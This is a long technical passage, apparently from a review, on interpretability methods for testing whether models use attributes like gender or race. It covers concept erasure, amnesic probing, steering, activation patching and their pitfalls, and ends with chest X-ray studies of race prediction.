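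Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points. Each point's first number, h₁, is unrelated to the attribute. The second, h₂, equals h₁ + 1 in one group and h₁ − 1 in the other. The table also includes mean projection, a simpler method that deletes the component along δ.

| Original h | a | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
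| (1, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first INLP probe uses h₂ − h₁, which separates the groups perfectly. After INLP removes this direction, a new probe can still classify three of the four points correctly, so INLP needs a second round. That round deletes everything that is left, including h₁, which carried no information about the attribute. Mean projection keeps h₁ but removes all of h₂. For LEACE, â(h) is (h₂ − h₁)/2, and subtracting δ·â(h) leaves the part of h₂ that comes from h₁. In this example, the regression residuals are the same as the LEACE results because the representation determines the group exactly.

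All these methods erase only linear information. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to word vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. The remaining nonlinear information matters little if the erasure is applied just before a linear head, which can't use it either. If the erasure is applied at an earlier layer, an unchanged output could mean that later layers use the nonlinear information it left behind.

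Even a linear score can carry some information about the group after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can have the same average in both groups without having an AUROC of 0.5. If one group's scores are −1, −1 and 2, and the other's are all 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 1/3. A cut-off of 1 would flag a third of the first group and nobody in the second.

### Keeping the output layer or training a new one

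After erasing the attribute, the researcher can feed the edited representations to the model's own output layer or train a new output layer on them. The two experiments test different things, although papers may call both results "performance after erasure".

Keeping the original layer after erasure tests whether the model used the erased information. That layer produced the original decisions, so a change in its output shows that those decisions depended on what was removed. Training a new layer after erasure tests whether the task needs the information. For example, erasing a changes the outputs of the head with weights (1, 0.5), so that head was using a. But if t alone is enough to diagnose pneumonia, a new head trained on what remains can diagnose the patients from t, so the task does not need a. Someone who ran only the second experiment might wrongly conclude that the original model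 had ignored the attribute.

The reverse mistake is less likely. A new output layer could have the same weights as the old one, so with enough data and proper fitting it should be at least as accurate on the edited representations. If accuracy drops even after retraining, the original layer would have lost accuracy too.

Belrose and colleagues ran both experiments on short biographies, using the language model BERT's representations to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier identified correctly, and combined the gaps across professions.

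| | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased, original output layer | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, new output layer | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The second row is evidence that much of the original classifier's gap depended on the erased direction. In the third row, most of the gap returns with the new classifier without that direction, probably because LEACE makes the averages equal over the whole dataset but not within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may still be decodable among, say, nurses alone.

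In their own experiments on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the output layer to get a fairer classifier that was still accurate. With BERT, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. These results are useful to a developer who plans to deploy the new classifier, but they don't measure how much the old one relied on gender.

### Amnesic probing

The best-known erasure experiment, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained linear probes for six properties on BERT's final representations, erased each property with INLP, and passed the edited representations to BERT's original word-prediction layer. If BERT uses a property, erasing it should make BERT predict fewer words correctly.

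Two controls help identify why accuracy falls after INLP deletes a property. The first deletes the same number of random directions, because deleting any large part of a representation is likely to do harm. The second is needed because INLP may also delete other properties that correlate with the target. It restores the target property's correct value as 32 additional numbers and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

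BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure. Accuracy was this high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
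| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing this information did no harm. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy and the largest effect when erased. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only about 0.085 in magnitude (p = 0.871).

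The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties it would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. The probe accuracies are also hard to compare, since always guessing the most common label would score 86% for named entities but 11% for grammatical relations. The effect of erasing grammatical relations is hard to attribute to the relations themselves, because erasing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations did almost as much damage. The contrast between coarse parts of speech and phrase boundaries is more convincing. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions, while erasing phrase boundaries had no such effect.

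Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect this pattern if the erasure had removed parts of speech and not just damaged the model at random.

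They also erased properties from earlier layers. With the words visible, probes could identify the 12 parts of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer, but erasure did the most damage in layer 11, where it caused a 41-point drop. After erasure from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Later layers could evidently reconstruct the property from what the erasure had left.

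### How practice has changed

Researchers now have more precise ways to erase a property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, then repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, and the other two removed between 12 and 45. These are the resulting word accuracies, again from a starting point of 94%:

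| Method and what it removed | Grammatical relation | 45 parts of speech | 12 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, property | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| INLP, random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection, property | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Mean projection, random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE, property | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| LEACE, random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

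The newer methods support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller than the original ones. Erasing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 85 or more. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. INLP nevertheless remains popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of it since 2024 in papers that mention neither alternative.

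The random control is easier to pass when few directions are erased, because removing a few random directions hardly affects the output. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, therefore consider this control uninformative in such cases. They propose also running the opposite experiment, "mnestic" probing, which keeps only the directions the probes found.

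More precise erasure also makes it possible to erase a property from every layer, so that later layers can't easily reconstruct it. Belrose and colleagues call this "concept scrubbing". They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer from the edited representations, and repeat this through the last layer. When they scrubbed parts of speech from the language model LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that predicts using only the frequency of each word or word fragment.

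Researchers have also begun to measure the quality of the intervention. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores completeness (C), how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity (S), how little it changes other properties. This selectivity is different from the one measured with control tasks. The reliability score is 2CS/(C + S), so an intervention that does nothing scores 0 because its completeness is 0, even though it is perfectly selective. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these measures on Llama-3-8B to compare four methods that replace a property's value instead of erasing it. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, derives both kinds of edit from a single framework.

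### Steering the representation

Steering, which Chen and colleagues used on their chatbot, adds a multiple of a chosen vector v to the representation:

h′ = h + λv

The coefficient λ sets the strength and direction of the push. Cyberey and colleagues first remove each input's existing component along v, measured from the average of neutral texts, so that every input starts from the same point. They scale v so that the range from λ = −1 to λ = 1 matches the attribute's range on ordinary validation texts, and run the model at steps of 0.2 across it. They estimate the sensitivity S as the slope of a line fitted to the outputs. To audit a credit-scoring model for gender, they remove explicit mentions of gender from the applications, steer from masculine to feminine, and check whether the slope is close enough to zero.

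If the output changes, the direction can influence it. This doesn't establish that the model uses the attribute, because moving a representation far along v can produce one that no real input would, and v may also contain correlates of the attribute.

A more cautious edit gives the representation a value that the model computes for real inputs. If v has length 1, the component of h along v is α = v·h, and the researcher replaces it with a target value α*:

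h′ = h + (α* − α)v

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about cause and effect, makes this edit and repeats it with a random direction as a control. Because the study tests the edit on only 80 items, it treats accuracy changes below about ten percentage points as inconclusive.

### Swapping a component between two inputs

The target value can also come from a second input. In this method, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, the researcher copies part of the model's activations on a source input into its run on a base input. Huang and Chang used it on their shape-counting model. To test for gender, the base might be a man's job application and the source a woman's. If the copied part holds gender and the model uses it, the decision on the man's application should move towards what it would be for a woman with the same qualifications.

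The hard part is knowing what to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. For the base input (0, 1) the sum is 0.60, so the answer is "no". Suppose we think that h₁ holds the first input, and copy it from a run on (1, 1), where it is also 0.60. The answer should become "yes", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The copy fails because each hidden number mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the representation by 20 degrees, its coordinates become x₁ and x₂ again. Copying the first of these and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the answer becomes "yes".

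Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The edited representation is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source]

where R is the rotation and D selects the coordinates to copy. The researcher specifies what the output should be after each swap and adjusts R to produce those outputs as often as possible, with the network itself frozen. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that have the expected result. In one of Geiger and colleagues' experiments, a network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike in being matched or mismatched. The search reached up to 100%, while the best result from swapping groups of individual neurons was 73%. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to copy, and the researchers applied it to the language model Alpaca.

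Unlike a probe, this search selects directions for their effect on the output. A high score is direct evidence that the chosen part of the representation can control the behaviour, but that part may hold something other than what the researcher intended. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues found a part of BERT's representation that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "taxi" implying "car". Further swaps showed that it could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Similarly, a part that seems to hold an applicant's gender might hold the applicant's name. A flexible search can also find directions that control a network with random weights if the network's layers are large enough, so researchers need to compare the score with one from an untrained network.

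Swaps can also show where in a network the information matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) copied whole representations at the position where a language model predicts the next word. Copying in the first three layers never made the model give the source input's answer, while copying at the best layer did so 92% to 98% of the time in all but the smallest models. But copying everything at once doesn't show which attribute was responsible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search as the same kind of copying, restricted to selected parts of a transformed representation.

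Combining a swap with a matched pair can show how much of a cue's effect on the output passes through each component. In the patient's notes example, changing "he" to "she" raises the total of head (1, 0.5) by 0.7. Copying only a from the "she" run into the "he" run raises it by 0.5, and copying only t raises it by 0.2. These two effects add up to 0.7 because the head is linear. In a nonlinear network the effects may not add up, and it is much harder to find a component that holds only the attribute.

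## How can a test of use mislead?

An intervention can leave a model's output unchanged even though the model uses the attribute, usually because the intervention missed the information the model relies on. It can also change the output even though the model does not use the attribute, because it damaged something else or put the model in a state that no real input produces.

### Copies that survive erasure

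A representation can hold the same information more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest case, a representation h = (y, y) that contains a yes-or-no attribute y twice. If the probe uses only the first number, deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the edited representations recovers y perfectly from the second number. If the rest of the model also uses the second number, the output stays the same, and a researcher who never fits a new probe may wrongly conclude that the model does not use y.

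Researchers had run into this problem earlier, when they tried to hide attributes. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained text classifiers on tweets together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the classifier's representation. They also trained the classifier to make those predictions fail. The adversary's final accuracy was near chance, but new classifiers trained on the finished representations could still predict the attributes better than chance.

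Jiang trained 60 small models to track a changing state, such as whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far. The models had to give the state as their answer, so they must have used it. Yet when Jiang deleted the probe's direction at one layer, the models' performance fell by at most 4.9% on two of the three tasks. A new probe fitted after the deletion came within two percentage points of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of the 60 models. The small drop in performance is therefore not evidence that the models didn't need the information.

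Jiang then used INLP, which repeatedly fits probes and deletes their directions, to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. In nine of ten combinations of model type and task, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. On the third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, deleting 100 random directions also reduced accuracy a lot, so Jiang compared the effects of deleting 32. Deleting the probes' directions removed 83% of a transformer's accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions.

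These drops may overstate the models' reliance on the state, because INLP can also delete information unrelated to its target, and removing random directions doesn't control for that. In larger pretrained models, INLP often removed too little. Only 4 of 16 erasures brought new probes down to chance within the limit of 256 directions. In one small model, INLP reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the model still solved the task, perhaps because the state survived in a nonlinear form.

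### Directions that decode well but do nothing

A researcher may also intervene on the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can result from the way a probe is fitted. They study regression probes, which predict a number such as a birth year. If we rotate the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each coordinate is

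w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the coordinate's covariance with the target in the sample, s² is its variance and n is the number of examples. The constant λ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, and ridge regression has λ > 0.

In a finite sample, even a coordinate unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. Its typical size is s·s_f/√n, where s_f is the target's standard deviation. Without regularisation, the weight is then about s_f/(s√n), which grows without limit as s shrinks. Here is an example with n = 10,000 and s_f = 1:

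| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| Unrelated | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

The unregularised probe points almost entirely along the unrelated coordinate. This barely affects its predictions, because that coordinate typically adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to them, while the related one adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. But swapping the component along the probe's direction between two inputs closes only about 0.06% of the gap between them on the related coordinate, so a model that relies on this coordinate will give practically the same answer as before. With a probe fitted by ridge regression, the same swap closes nearly all of the gap.

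Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts, each about a different person. Every prompt ended in "was born in 19". They copied the component along a chosen direction from one person's representation into another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the first person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which chooses a direction for its effect on the output.

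| Direction | Error in decoding birth year | Error in decade after the swap | Angle to the alignment search's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error without any intervention is also 13.7, so intervening on the direction that decoded best had no useful effect. An ordinary held-out test would have raised suspicion here. When the researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the data, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on that data to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28.

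Low error on held-out examples doesn't guarantee that steering along a probe's directions will work. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the least-squares probe decoded held-out examples with less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error, yet steering along its directions had almost no effect. Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because the problem also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. They leave open where the small covariances came from in that case.

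Too much regularisation also made interventions worse, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the λ that gives the most accurate intervention. That is easy for birth years, where the correct effect is known, but an auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model uses sex. Choosing the λ with the largest effect would favour a positive result unless the auditor measured the effect again on new inputs. One alternative that needs no tuning is to use the direction the weights approach as λ grows. The weights become proportional to the covariances, and for a two-group attribute this is the direction of δ, the difference between the groups' average representations. But δ also includes everything else that differs between the groups.

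The theory covers regression probes, but most probes for sensitive attributes are logistic. Jiang found a similar problem with logistic probes, which researchers often fit after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance. Converting the probe back to the original scale gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained model fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, the representations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered performance by 0.02%, while deleting 256 directions with INLP removed 89% of the accuracy above chance.

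### What the probe reads and what changes the answer

Even a direction that affects the output can combine features that matter to the model with features that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model that they instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each representation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 16,384:

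h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

A probe with weights w computes approximately Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), where dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is how active the feature is on a given input. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe, and by gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in fᵢ. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

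They then subtracted 16 features at a time from the representation and let the model answer. The results are averages over five runs with 600 statements each:

| Features removed | Answers that switched | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
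| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of answers. A researcher who removed only the 16 best-aligned features would have seen a third of that effect. Alignment ignores a feature's activity, fᵢ, and a well-aligned feature that is seldom active contributes little to either the probe or the answer. The first row shows that a probe can help identify influential features if the researcher also takes their activity into account.

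The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the switches in its answers don't reflect a general breakdown. They also didn't make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 switches went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study mainly covers one layer of one model. The autoencoder also only approximates the representations, so its features may miss some of what the model uses.

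Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of the main experiment because its direction depended so much on regularisation. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every setting they tried, but only about four of the top 30 features under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty.

### Erasing more than the attribute

An intervention that removes the attribute may also damage other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures how completely interventions on BERT change the targeted attribute and how much else they alter. The task is to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The paper intervenes on the number of the subject ("boy") and checks whether this also affects the encoded number of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

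Validation probes measure what an intervention did. They are trained on separate sentences in which the grammatical numbers of the subject and the other noun are unrelated. If the two were correlated, a probe for one could partly rely on the other, as Kumar and colleagues showed. Completeness measures how closely the probe's probabilities for the subject's number match the intended ones, which are 100% for the new value after a replacement and 50/50 after an erasure. Selectivity measures how little the probabilities for the other noun's number change.

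Suppose that after an erasure, the validation probe still gives the subject an 85% chance of being singular. This is 0.35 away from the intended 0.5, and the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.35/0.5 = 0.30. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 90% to 70%, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Reliability, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.30 × 0.78/(0.30 + 0.78) = 0.43. The linear erasure methods scored about that well in BERT's last layer:

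| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear replacement) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three nonlinear replacement methods | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP (linear erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each representation to the other side of their boundaries. BERT's choices had been 98.6% correct, and in most settings AlterRep reversed nearly all of them. The two methods could lead to very different conclusions about how much BERT uses the subject's number. But AlterRep also changed information about the other noun, so its effect may not come entirely from the subject.

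It is unsettled which method is best. These scores come from a February 2025 version of the paper, in which nonlinear replacement was the most reliable method in the first nine layers and linear replacement in the last three. The version published that December concludes that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable. In both versions, selectivity covers only the properties that the researchers thought to measure.

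The low completeness of erasure may also be partly an artefact of the validation probes. Every English sentence of this kind has a singular or a plural subject, so the probes were trained without examples of subjects with neither number and may misclassify them. The model's later layers also had no such examples in training and may process them wrongly.

### Representations that no input produces

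Steering can have large effects through parts of a model that are normally inactive. Suppose a later layer adds max(0, s − 2) to the output, where s is the component along the steering vector. If s lies between 0 and 1 for every real input, this term is 0 for all of them. But if a researcher steers s from 1 to 4, the term becomes 2 and changes the output, even though it has no effect on real inputs.

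Keeping each edited component within its normal range prevents this particular error. The edited representation can still combine normal values in a way that no input does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate the danger with a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

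The first hidden number varies with x, but the output ignores it. The second can affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two. Copying the component along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the signal. The edit took the difference between the inputs from the first number and transferred part of it to the second, activating a pathway that Makelov and colleagues call dormant.

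They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work traced how the model passes on which name came first, and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which processes each word position separately. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers and uses a weight matrix to turn them into 768, so changing the 3,072 numbers along at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on the MLP's output.

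Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order inside this block and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. They copied the component along each direction between sentences with opposite name orders. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. Values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

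| What they copied | Block: preference lost | Block: answers switched | Residual stream: preference lost | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the residual stream, the disconnected part was approximated as the directions that three important later components do not use, and removing it made little difference. Inside the block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. Overfitting to particular names can't explain the result, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from those in the search.

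Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the three-number network, both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same procedure gives 2.6 for the suspicious direction v. If we first rescale the shortened vectors to length 1, both give the full 5. With or without rescaling, the check fails to single out v in this network.

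Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They see a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The share of preference lost can also be large when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the correct name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, about 50% of the model's preference for it would be lost. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

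The two groups still disagree about what the edit explains. Wu and colleagues compare the three-number network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, and regard the second copy as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in that network, because rotating the hidden numbers can make v play the role of h₃. But they find it implausible that so many blocks in a real model contain pairs of signals that cancel. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which suggests that the search would succeed whatever the block had learned. For an audit, the most informative result is the effect of copying the whole block, because it shows how the block's normal response to name order affects the answer.

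### What "use" means when effects cancel

Cancellation can also mislead a researcher who erases an attribute. Return to the pneumonia network with task signal t and attribute a, and let

h₁ = t + 0.5a, h₂ = a, output = h₁ − 0.5h₂ = t

Perhaps X-rays of one group make the disease look worse than it is, and the network has learned to correct for this. The output doesn't depend on a, but a probe can read a perfectly from h₂. If a researcher erases h₂ by setting it to 0 for everyone, the output becomes t + 0.5a. For two patients with t = 0.8 and a threshold of 1, the results are:

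| a | h | Original output | Output with h₂ set to 0 | Output with a erased from both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8, no flag | 0.8, no flag | 0.8, no flag |
| 1 | (1.3, 1) | 0.8, no flag | 1.3, flag | 0.8, no flag |

The erasure created the dependence on group membership that it was supposed to detect. In the last column, the researcher assumes that t has the same average in both groups and subtracts δ(a − ā) with δ = (0.5, 1). This removes a from both numbers, and the output stays at 0.8.

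Whether the network "uses" a depends on what the intervention changes. If we change a everywhere it appears in the representation, the output stays the same, so the network does not use the attribute in the sense defined at the start. If we change only h₂, the output changes, because the network uses that component to keep a out of the result. An auditor who asks whether patients with the same signs of disease get different diagnoses because of their group needs the first result, while an engineer who wants to delete h₂ needs the second.

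Similarly, in Gemma, as Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that ranked high on both of their lists, the share of switched answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The last features removed had been pushing the answer in the opposite direction.

### Controls for intervention tests

If the output doesn't change after an erasure, the researcher should first fit a new probe to the edited representations, at the same layer and at later ones. A new probe would also expose the partial erasure in the pneumonia example. If t is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probe would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on h₁. A nonlinear probe also helps detect information that linear erasure leaves behind.

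The probe and the intervention also have to act on the same numbers. Jiang found that, for one family of models, standard software returns the last layer's representation after an extra normalisation, while an intervention usually changes it before that normalisation. Another quick check is to compare the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions. Jiang disregards the result of deleting a single direction when the first is less than three times the second.

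A positive control shows whether the test can detect use. In a pneumonia model, the researcher could apply the same erasure to the signs of pneumonia, which the model has to use. If the diagnoses still don't change, then unchanged diagnoses after erasing sex are only weak evidence that the model doesn't use sex. The researcher should also count how many individual diagnoses change, because average accuracy can stay constant while some patients gain a pneumonia diagnosis and others lose one. Even with these checks, the test may miss use because the model compensates for the erasure. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which do little until a researcher disables another component and then take over its function.

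If the output changes, the researcher needs to know whether any edit of that size would have changed it. Random directions used for comparison should match the probe's directions in variance as well as number. In Jiang's experiments, deleting single random directions with about the same variance as the probe's reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4% of its value. Validation probes for age, disease severity and other likely correlates can show what else the edit altered. The answers should also still be well formed.

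Besides comparing an alignment search with one on an untrained network, the researcher should test the direction it finds on inputs that were not used in the search. Wu and colleagues criticise one of Makelov and colleagues' other experiments on this ground, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the second fact's answer.

A researcher can compare copying a component's activation along one direction with copying its whole activation between matched inputs. If only the single-direction copy changes the output, the component may contain effects that cancel out, or a pathway that real inputs do not activate. In either case, the component's normal response to the attribute does not change the decision on those inputs.

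## What have chest X-ray studies found about race, sex and age?

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether networks that detect disease in chest X-rays also use the patient's race. The dispute began when *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally think is almost impossible. Later studies measured three different things: how well a probe can decode race from a disease model, how much the model's predictions depend on race, and how much its performance differs between racial groups. A model can be high on one of these measures without being high on the others.

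### Predicting race from an image

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race, so their main results concern the information in the images and not how, or whether, disease models use it. They used three large collections of X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99 for new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when they tested a network on a collection from another hospital.

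To find out what the networks were detecting, the researchers tried to predict race from possible confounders alone. Body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels gave 0.52 to 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. The networks also predicted race about as well for patients with no recorded disease as for everyone. These tests make it unlikely that the networks were just recognising heavier patients or particular diseases. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which runs 13 detection methods on a model's representations, also found signs of sex and race among patients with the same diagnosis. However, only about a third of the methods found these signs after it excluded three that always give a positive result.

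The networks could still predict race after Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest pixels, which removes much of the bone, and after they filtered images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Predictions from one ninth of an image were usually almost as accurate as those from the whole. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the result. Since they define race as a social category, the networks must have been detecting something physical or technical that correlates with it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites later evidence that one technical factor, the position in which the patient is X-rayed, contributes a lot.

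Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that disease models wrongly classify Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Gichoya and colleagues later combined this finding with their own results on predicting race and wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A network trained to predict race can do so, and a network trained to detect disease makes more errors in some groups, but neither fact shows that the disease network uses race.

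### What retraining the last layer can show

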